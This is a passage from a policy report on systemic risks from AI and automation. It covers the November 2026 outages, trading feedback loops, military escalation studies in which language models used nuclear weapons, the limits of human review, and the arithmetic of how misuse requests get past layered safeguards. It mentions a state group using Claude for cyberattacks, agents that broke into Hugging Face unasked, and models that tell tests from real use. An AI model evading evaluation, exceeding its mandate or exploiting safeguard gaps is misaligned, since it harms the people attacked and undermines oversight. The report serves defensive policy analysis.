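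Later evidence supports the urgency. Amazon's cloud business recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the fix, according to the timeline in Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Security companies at first saw only attempts. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* then reported that decoy servers belonging to the researcher Adel Karimi had captured an attack that successfully ran commands on an unpatched version of PHP, and that a second expert had verified it. Root.cz also described another flaw that had no fix at the time, and PHP's developers advised switching off one feature to guard against it.

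### The outages of November 2026

Three weeks after the PHP emergency, several large American systems failed within six days.

| System | Date and duration | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 (email and office software) | 12–13 November, just under 24 hours | A defect in a fix from July, extra traffic and missing server capacity |
| US air traffic control | 13 November, ground stop of more than 4 hours | A badly configured router that flooded the network (preliminary finding) |
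| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November, from the morning to about 6:30 p.m. Eastern Time | A software bug |
| Internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November, duration not public | Scheduled maintenance |

Microsoft published the most detailed explanation. The defect was in its gateway servers, which pass traffic to services such as the email system Exchange Online. Under heavy load, the defect made tasks queue for the same resource until the server stopped responding. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, the code had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft moved the chat service Teams onto the gateway that Exchange Online used. An unrelated problem had also removed nearly 14% of capacity, which by itself raised the load on each remaining server by about 16%.

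When servers began to stall at the busiest time of the American day, Microsoft's traffic system sent their users to the servers that still worked. Rerouting normally keeps a service running, but here it triggered the same defect in the healthy servers, and more than 80% of them became unresponsive in less than two hours. Barriers between regions should have contained the damage but failed because of a separate fault. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* reports that Teams could move to another gateway and recovered early, while Exchange Online had no such option.

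The outage lasted from about 11:20 a.m. Eastern Time on Thursday to 11:10 a.m. on Friday, according to STL.News' *Three Major Outages* (2026). In Britain, staff in hospitals and GP surgeries lost email and other systems for sharing patient information, Business Standard reports, citing The Guardian. The failure also broke connectors that feed OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, according to Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026). A company that bought AI from both developers as a precaution could have lost part of both services at once.

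The air-traffic failure began with a contractor's routine job in El Dorado, Arkansas. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the preliminary findings that Bryan Bedford, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gave Congress on 1 December. A technician from L3Harris, the company that runs the FAA's network, tried to install a new router in October and gave up. He tried again on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre-optic line kept the router from configuring itself. He forced the installation through, which set off a flood of signals over a backup copper line.

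*New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the flood made communications and data unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day but said the ground stop did not cause all of them. Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks* gives a lower count of about 9,200, from the tracking service FlightAware. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy put the economic cost in the billions of dollars, Protos reports. If he is right, this one router caused a loss above the billion-dollar threshold in some frontier AI laws, though AI is not known to have contributed.

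The companies still dispute who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. The flood overwhelmed Cisco's routers, and Cisco says L3Harris put the new Juniper devices in the wrong part of the network with a broadcasting feature switched on. Juniper's owner says its device worked as the installer had configured it. Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* reports all three positions.

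JPMorgan Chase blamed the outage on a bug in its internal hardware systems, but an FBI official traced it to a software release earlier that day, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. Customers of other banks also complained, but those banks' own systems were working. A JPMorgan spokesperson quoted in Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers* said that only transactions with JPMorgan's own customers had slowed. The disruption came from one large bank delaying its partners, not from a flaw that many banks shared.

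Less is known about the NSA incident than about the others. The agency described a temporary degradation during scheduled maintenance and said its mission-critical capabilities had kept working, according to IBTimes UK's *NSA's Classified Communications Network Goes Down*. That account is compatible with a Wall Street Journal report, cited in IBTimes UK's *From FAA Flight Halts to NSA Net* (2026), that officials had taken the network offline to apply an update and patch.

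### What AI had to do with it

Officials and commentators made three different claims about these outages, often in the same interview: that AI caused them directly, that flaws found by AI forced organisations to patch in a hurry, and that the outages were unrelated to AI.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that he believed "super intelligence" was responsible for the outages, citing a technology contact he would not name (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages*). The contact theorized that programs that write and repair code could overwhelm slower systems. The AI critic Gary Marcus shared that intuition and doubted that the companies had been fully candid.

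The published evidence suggests otherwise. Microsoft says that AI agents were not involved, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage*. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* reports that a person forced the router installation in Arkansas and that Duffy said the FAA's new AI tool had played no role. These denials do not settle whether a coding model helped write Microsoft's July fix or JPMorgan's release, but so far that is only a possibility.

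The claim about hurried patching has better support. *AI is driving a wave of system patches* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the outages at the NSA and banks. According to The Insider's *Конгресс США уведомили, что массовые сбои компьютерных систем вызваны попытками устранить уязвимости*, The Washington Sun, citing three people familiar with closed briefings, reported that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress much the same. *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also linked JPMorgan's trouble to patching and compared it to the sore arm after a vaccine.

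Companies are clearly under pressure to patch. Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security company Qualys in Head Topics' *Bank Regulators Probe JPMorgan Chase Outage as AI-Driven Patching Strains Systems* (2026). But this pressure cannot explain every outage. The stated causes of two of them do not point to hurried patching, since Microsoft's defective fix had been in place since July and the FAA's contractor was replacing copper wire with fibre. Hurried patching is a likely cause at the NSA and a plausible one at JPMorgan, where the evidence is second-hand and the bank has only acknowledged a bug.

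Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said there was no indication that the outages were related. T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company, replied that pure coincidence was "statistically improbable". How improbable it is depends on how often such outages normally happen. If they occur independently at an average of two a week, a week with six or more will happen by chance about once every 14 months on average, but if they average one a fortnight, it will happen less than once every 1,300 years. The count also depends on which outages people include, and by 17 November they were including an hour-long fault on the National Weather Service's website.

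AI could have raised the risk of several outages at once, as Warner said, even if no attacker, vendor or update connected them, as Clayton said. If hundreds of organisations must patch in the same month, their chances of a bad patch rise together, even though each makes its own mistake.

### Staged updates and stress tests

A supplier can reduce the risk of common-mode failures by releasing an update to a few machines and watching them before extending it to the rest. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* explains that in 2020 Microsoft normally released updates in five "rings" over several days, beginning with one that held no customer data. That year a defect in the release system, which all five rings shared, sent a change to all of them at once and prevented it from being undone automatically.

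Staging works best on defects that appear quickly. If a defect shows only under traffic that occurs one day in 200, a five-day release has about a 2.5% chance of revealing it. Microsoft's July fix ran worldwide for three months without trouble. L3Harris had installed the same type of router at least 68 times without problems, according to WPXI's *FAA leader to face Congress*.

Engineers use stress tests to look for these rarer conditions. Microsoft tested its fix under load, but mainly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores. The restart also needed testing, because the waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers each time engineers brought them back. In a useful test, engineers would therefore run the system on the hardware in actual use, remove some capacity, add traffic from a neighbouring service and then try to restart everything.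 Customers can run a simpler version by working for a day as if their main supplier were down.

All of this takes time, which helps attackers. Google has warned that attackers now use AI to examine software updates, work out which flaw each one fixes and build an attack without human involvement. Machines in the last ring stay exposed until the update reaches them. One compromise is to patch the most dangerous flaws immediately and stage the others. About 100,000 vulnerabilities became public in 2026, and attackers are known to have used 1,363 of them, or 1.4%, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck in Head Topics. But a flaw is added to that count only after an attack. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems, so this strain may be temporary.

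### Manual fallback and a second supplier

On 22 November, the automated system that calculates aircraft weight and balance for Delta Air Lines had problems. Staff used manual workarounds, and flights to and from Atlanta were delayed but still flew. Staff have to practise a fallback like this, and it has to be slow enough to be safe while still fast enough to be useful. A hospital that has cut its triage staff because a model does the work can't handle its usual number of patients on paper. The fallback also must not depend on the component that failed. At the FAA, the problem affected both primary and backup lines.

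Using several suppliers makes the worst case rarer. If five of the ten hospitals buy their tool from one company and five from another, and the two tools fail independently, all ten hospitals fail together about once in 27 years instead of three to four times a year. However, at least five hospitals now fail on about seven days a year, twice as often as before. This is a good trade if the other five can take the extra patients. With AI models, the benefit is smaller than in this example because models from different developers share many of their errors.

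Diversity also adds components to secure. If each tool has a 2% chance a year of letting an attacker in, a hospital that runs both, one as a backup, has a chance of nearly 4%. Its staff must test and patch two products, though many teams cannot keep up with one. The products also have to work together. Duffy and Cisco say that Cisco and Juniper routers can do so if engineers integrate them properly, but in Arkansas the trouble arose where two makers' equipment was combined.

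### Rules for critical suppliers

A single hospital or small bank has little power to make a large supplier test its updates better. The American Bankers Association told Congress in 2024 that most banks rely on vendors for AI services (*ABA encourages lawmakers to take steps to improve AI use, safety*, ABA Banking Journal, 2024). ABA Banking Journal also reported that in September 2026 US banking agencies promised to supervise more closely the core technology providers whose practices "unreasonably limit" small banks' ability to check them or negotiate terms. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force for banks and insurers since January 2025, goes further by letting financial supervisors designate a technology supplier as critical and inspect it directly.

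Supervision only helps if someone enforces it. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* reports that the FAA adopted procedures to make network changes safer after a similar router failure in 2009, but Bedford told Congress he did not think they had been effective. According to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*, Duffy told senators that neither L3Harris nor the FAA had monitored the network well enough. He also accused L3Harris of withholding its logs from the day of the failure, though the company says it gave full access. A sector rule could settle the question of access in advance by requiring critical suppliers to keep such records and hand them over within a fixed time.

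## Automated systems that react to each other too fast for people to intervene

Closer supervision of suppliers would not help when companies use different suppliers but their systems react to one another. In the invented blackout, the three neighbouring companies' agents made the outage larger by correctly following their own rules. Engineers might have phoned the other control rooms before acting, but the agents acted within seconds.

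### Normal accidents and their critics

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they happen often. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators can't observe directly and have to infer from a few indicators. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part immediately affects the next because there is no slack between them. At Three Mile Island, a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators that a critical valve was closed. Complexity lets small faults like these combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling spreads the effects before anyone understands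 them.

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, applied normal accident theory to AI. Many AI models are opaque, and in markets, computer networks and warfare they can react faster than a nuclear reactor. Maas adds that safety devices can cause accidents too, because a monitor or automatic cut-off is another part that can fail unnoticed, and operators who trust it may take bigger risks. He expects less trouble where people carry out a program's decisions slowly enough to catch errors, or where everyone involved wants safety and shares lessons, as in healthcare, but neither condition holds between opposing armies.

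Researchers who study high-reliability organisations disagree that accidents are inevitable. They point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run dangerous systems for years with few disasters, and credit habits such as studying near misses and letting staff report mistakes without fear of punishment. The two views are hard to test against each other because a long safe record may come from good management or from luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to test them in 1993 using the history of American nuclear forces, and found so many close calls that he largely sided with Perrow.

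The high-reliability approach depends on people recognising near misses, but Maas points out that for some AI systems, nobody knows what a near miss would look like.

### A loop between two trading programs

Suppose a pension fund uses a program to sell a large block of shares. Every minute, the program sells 10% of the number of shares that the whole market traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. This seems cautious, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. A fast trading firm uses a second program that buys shares and resells them within seconds, often to similar programs.

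Other investors trade 10,000 shares a minute, and the fund's program starts by selling a tenth of that, or 1,000 shares. The fast programs trade these shares among themselves until a long-term buyer takes them, and each trade adds to the total volume. If every share changes hands 12 times, the volume rises to 22,000. The fund's program, which sells a tenth of the previous minute's volume, therefore sells 2,200 shares in the second minute, 3,640 in the third and 5,368 in the fourth. Its sales have grown more than fivefold with no new long-term buyers, so the price falls, even though all the programs have followed their rules.

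More generally, if the fund's program sells a fraction *f* of the last minute's volume and each share changes hands *k* times, each extra share sold leads to *f* × *k* extra sales in the next minute. Sales keep growing if this product is above 1 and level off if it is below 1. With 5 changes of hands instead of 12, the product is 0.5 and sales settle at 2,000 a minute. The same two programs could therefore run harmlessly for years and become unstable on a day when long-term buyers hold back.

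### The flash crash of May 2010

Something similar happened on 6 May 2010 in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash, and the times below come from their report, as quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

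| Eastern Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company's program begins to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 9% of the previous minute's volume |
| 2:41–2:44 | The price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Fast traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders have shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning; the exchange's software halts trading for five seconds |
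| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| 3:08 | The E-Mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

In the 2010 flash crash, more than $500 billion of market value disappeared in less than five minutes, according to Korsmo (2014). Critch and Russell put the loss at over a trillion dollars and credit people with stopping the fall, but the trading halt that preceded the E-Mini's recovery was automatic.

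The role of the fund's program is still debatable. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected that the fund's orders made up less than 9% of trading while the program ran. This proves little, because the fund had set the program to aim for 9%, and the total included all the contracts that fast traders were passing back and forth. Kirilenko and colleagues studied the trading records and concluded that fast traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by selling into the last remaining buy orders ahead of slower traders. The official report drew on their early analysis, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, blamed a combination of market anxiety, scarce buyers and the selling program, and saw "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*), which is close to what Perrow would have expected.

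### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent out its orders, and nobody checked the eighth. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that program on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the function that signalled to the old program that an order was complete, without retesting the program. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how these mistakes combined when the market opened on 1 August.

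While processing 212 customer orders, Knight Capital's eighth server made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, came close to bankruptcy and paid a $12 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

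This case supports both theories of accidents. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the loss. Nobody acted on the 97 e-mails about the error that Knight's system sent staff before the market opened, either. A high-reliability organisation would probably have done better. But the attempted repair is a clear example of a normal accident. Staff trying to find the fault removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old program on those servers too.

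The flash crash and Knight's loss are evidence that automated systems can do great damage before people understand a fault. Neither involved a modern AI model, so they don't indicate how often AI agents will do such damage.

### What financial authorities wrote about AI agents

In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a trading program that learns, instead of following fixed rules, could learn that it earns more in a crisis and act to make one more likely, without anyone asking it to. The Committee also warned that similar models at many firms could take the same positions and sell them together. It did not report that either had happened.

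The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities, but its decisions do not bind them. In June 2026 it published a draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), and on 15 October it issued the final version. The Board warned that highly autonomous agents may act "unpredictably or outside intended boundaries" and disrupt connected systems, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). It now wants firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. It also dropped earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

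This is guidance on managing agents inside a firm more than a finding about markets. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that financial firms already use agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*, by the blogger elmerdata, points out that the Board's 31 August letter to G20 governments focused on cyberattacks and did not call autonomous agents a systemic risk. An approval trigger can work for an unusually large payment, but it can't stop a loop of thousands of small trades that each stay below the limit.

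### False warnings and automated escalation

Maas discusses a military version of the flash crash, a "flash war", in which competing systems escalate a conflict that neither side wanted. For example, one country's coastal radar might mistake a flock of birds for drones and start jamming radio signals. The neighbouring country's software could treat the jamming as the start of an attack and launch interceptors. The first country's software would then detect real aircraft. Each response would be reasonable given the one before. There is no public record of such a war.

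In some recorded accidents, warning systems were wrong. In the 2003 Iraq War, American Patriot air-defence batteries misidentified friendly aircraft and shot them down, killing three allied airmen. Crews had to authorise the shots, but Maas attributes the failure partly to automation bias, since operators approved the system's requests out of habit.

Officers who faced false nuclear warnings did better than the Patriot crews. In November 1979, an exercise simulating a Soviet attack appeared on live American warning screens, and staff checked the raw satellite and radar data and found no sign of missiles. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. He had a few minutes to decide and a reason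 to doubt the warning that did not come from the system itself, whereas the Patriot crews had little of either.

Like the monitors for AI agents, an extremely accurate warning system can still give mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a system checks for missiles every minute and gives a false alarm in one check in a million, or about once every two years. If the probability of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, only about 1 alarm in 500 will be real. An operator who knows only that the system is right 99.9999% of the time will probably assume that an alarm is almost certainly real.

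### Language models in crisis games

Several research teams have let language models play leaders in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of the same model run eight invented countries. Each turn, the models chose from a list of actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. All five models tested escalated in some games, often in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

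That experiment had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices agreed with the experts' in many respects, but could be more aggressive and shifted noticeably when the scenario changed.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, and no model chose to give in, even when losing.

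Payne's result is striking, but it is weak evidence of how likely war is. It comes from 21 games in which nobody could die and nuclear use was one of the listed moves. The models were trained on a great deal of fiction and strategy writing, and may have responded as if the exercise were a story. No nuclear state has announced that a language model will order its launches. A more realistic concern is that a model will advise tired officials in a real crisis. The experiments are a good reason for caution about that use, because they show that plausible advice can be aggressive and can change with small details of the question.

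### Trading halts and speed limits

A trading halt interrupts the loop in which programs react to each other's trades. During the five-second pause at the Chicago exchange, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades occurred (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The pause gave buyers time to return. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more use of short pauses followed by an organised reopening. They prefer this to taxes or limits on fast trading because they expect firms to pass those costs on to slower investors.

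The pause covered only one market. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in volatile shares, but other exchanges followed different rules, and the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, said such differences had made the disruption worse (Euromoney's *FX comment*). US regulators and exchanges then introduced pauses that halted trading in a share on all American markets at once.

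A halt by the exchange also comes late for a single firm in trouble. A limit inside the firm can stop its trading sooner if software enforces it. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. At that morning's average rate, the account would have passed the limit in about one second. But a tight automatic limit will also stop legitimate business, and a firm that suddenly withdraws from a falling market leaves even fewer buyers.

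No authority can stop both sides in a military conflict at once, as an exchange can when it halts trading. A country that slows its air defences may lose them if its opponent doesn't slow down too. Unilateral delay is more practical for decisions that don't have to be fast, such as retaliation by a country whose submarines would survive a first strike.

### When human approval becomes a formality

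Many proposals for controlling fast automated systems would require a person to approve what a machine does. Knight's system traded too fast for anyone to approve individual trades. But the firm's staff also failed at the easier task of noticing that something was wrong and disconnecting the system, even though they had 45 minutes. Senior employees saw the position growing when the market opened but lacked the information to decide what to do. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limits, fell behind when trading was heavy, and gave no automatic alert. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the shares came from.

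Human approval of a system's recommendations is a real check only if the person has time to investigate and some information that doesn't come from that system. It works better if the person can refuse without being punished. An officer may lose his job for rejecting ten correct warnings, but if he approves a wrong one he can say that he followed the machine. Maas borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator whose main function is to take the blame after an accident. An organisation can measure how well its staff check recommendations by inserting false ones into an exercise and counting how many they approve.

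The limits of human review at scale shaped the recommendations in the Financial Stability Board's June draft, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. A second AI system can monitor the first at the necessary speed, but it adds another part that can fail. Maas makes the same objection to safety devices in general.

### Nuclear pledges and hotlines

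In 2022, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision itself. Russia joined neither statement. The United States and China have since begun talks on AI incidents more generally.

Under the narrower of the two pledges, AI could process the satellite data, estimate the size of an attack and rank the possible responses, as long as a president gave the order. If the president had six minutes and no other source of information, the human decision would be close to a formality. The broader pledge covers this problem in principle, but outsiders can't inspect nuclear command systems to check whether a state is keeping to it.

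Wider agreement on military AI is also weak. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed non-binding principles on its use, but the United States and China did not.

Hotlines can help when a machine has made a mistake that one government wants to explain to another. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban Missile Crisis harder to resolve. A hotline can help limit a conflict that automated systems have started, but people can't talk fast enough to prevent the first exchange of attacks. It also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

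## Safeguards that fail to stop misuse

Policy writers count some misuse of AI as a system failure, although nobody says a kitchen knife has malfunctioned when someone uses it in a stabbing. They do so because the developer knew that its model had a dangerous ability and put safeguards around it, and the safeguards did not hold. In the hypothetical blackout, the saboteur meant to cause harm, but a filter should have stopped his hidden command.

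In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's coding tool to try to break into about 30 organisations, including banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. HSToday's *Chinese State Hackers Weaponized AI to Launch Dozens of Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports Anthropic's estimate that its model, Claude, did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for four to six decisions per target. Claude was doing what its users wanted, unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face unasked, and the safeguards failed to detect the purpose of the requests. After its monitoring found the campaign, Anthropic disrupted it over the following ten days.

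The term "safeguard failure" fits less well when a developer never built a safeguard or did not know about the ability that was misused. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A standard that counted only broken safeguards would favour developers that built none. The standard therefore has to cover the safeguards a developer should have had, given what it knew or could have found out.

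### Four layers

Developers place several safeguards one behind another, an approach engineers call defence in depth. Some of the most important controls belong to other organisations.

| Layer | What it examines | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The request, as the model itself understands it | The developer, through training |
| Filters | Requests and answers, using a separate program | The developer or deployer |
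| Account checks | Who is asking, and how they use the model over time | The developer or deployer |
| Controls outside AI | A DNA order, or activity on a computer network | DNA suppliers, and the organisations under attack |

Refusals are the easiest safeguard to advertise. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of bioweapons requests. That figure depends on which requests the testers chose. If the other 2% are the ones a skilled person would write, the model is much less safe than it appears. A model can also refuse too often. A vaccine researcher who can't get an answer about a dangerous virus may switch to a product with fewer safeguards.

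Account checks can reduce this conflict, because a developer can give a verified laboratory more access than an anonymous customer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards for biological AI models, recommends such tiered access and monitoring after release, and says that no single safeguard is enough. It adds that when developers connect a model to laboratory equipment or biological databases, the whole system needs safeguards, not just the model.

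### What the layers add up to

Suppose refusals, filters and account checks each miss 10% of dangerous requests. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of those requests get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they share a weakness, the requests that get past one can also get past the others, and all three together can miss up to 10%, as many as one would alone.

Even a small overlap in the weaknesses of layered safeguards can greatly increase the share of dangerous requests that get past all of them. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of dangerous requests when tested alone. If their misses were independent, 0.1% of these requests would get past all three. But if 1% exploit a weakness common to all three layers and the remaining misses are independent, about 1.07% get through, nearly eleven times as many. Some overlap is likely in practice. Kim and colleagues found that language models share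 many of their errors, so a filter built on a language model may miss the same requests as the model it protects.

People can also try more than once. If the layers miss a fraction *m* of attempts, the probability of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *m* is 0.1%, the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is 63%. The chance passes 50% after about 65 attempts with the small overlap, and after about 690 without it.

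A developer can lower the number of attempts (*n*) as well as the chance that each one succeeds (*m*). If it closes an account after ten blocked requests, one person's chance of success falls to about 1%, provided they can't open another account. But a hundred people with ten attempts each bring the chance that at least one succeeds back to 63%.

An additional independent layer that also misses 10% would cut the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts gets through from 63% to about 9.5%. Controls outside AI are good candidates, since a DNA supplier examines a physical order instead of a conversation and doesn't use the AI developer's software. These controls still have to be very good, because, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues, a biosecurity system can work 99.9% of the time and fail catastrophically if one competent person finds the gap.

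These figures are probabilities of getting a dangerous answer, not of causing mass harm, which also depends on what people can do with the answer.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best direct evidence on biology is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. A random 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet alone. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and participants had to work out the methods for themselves.

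| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for cell culture came close. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly lowered the chance of success or substantially raised it. People with the models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video, unlike text, can show hand movements.

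The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned ordinary novices into capable virologists, but it is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. So few people finished that the trial lost most of its statistical power. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

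The result also reflects the models available at the time. GPT-5 reached participants on day 28, and later generations such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 did not yet exist. Hong and colleagues say that the trial may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk, because models, specialised biology tools and people's skill in using them are all improving. The trial did test a bad case in one respect, since the models ran without their safety filters. The task was also easier than a real attempt, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the steps separately.

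Language models helped novices much more in tests done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. Both studies can be right, because working with living cells takes more than knowing the correct next step.

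The risk from skilled users is harder to dismiss. Hong and colleagues point out that a trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question, and they cite work in which AI sped up trained researchers. A null result among novices is therefore weak evidence about a small group that already has a competent scientist. Developers assess this risk themselves, and outsiders have begun to check their work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and called its review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*. Such a review can find errors in a developer's reasoning, but it can't replace an experiment with trained biologists.

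### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from a published sequence normally needs synthetic DNA, which specialist companies make to order. A supplier that screens orders compares each one with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

Many suppliers of synthetic DNA already screen orders voluntarily. Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, calls this "largely an honor system" (Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the business. The average quality of screening is also a poor measure of protection, because people with bad intentions don't choose suppliers at random. If nine suppliers in ten screened perfectly and the tenth didn't screen,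 an order placed with a random supplier would have a 10% chance of escaping screening, but an order placed deliberately with the tenth would be certain to escape it.

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy for research that receives federal money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that an approved screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A recipient can lose its funding for up to five years for violations. The policy takes full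 effect in October 2027.

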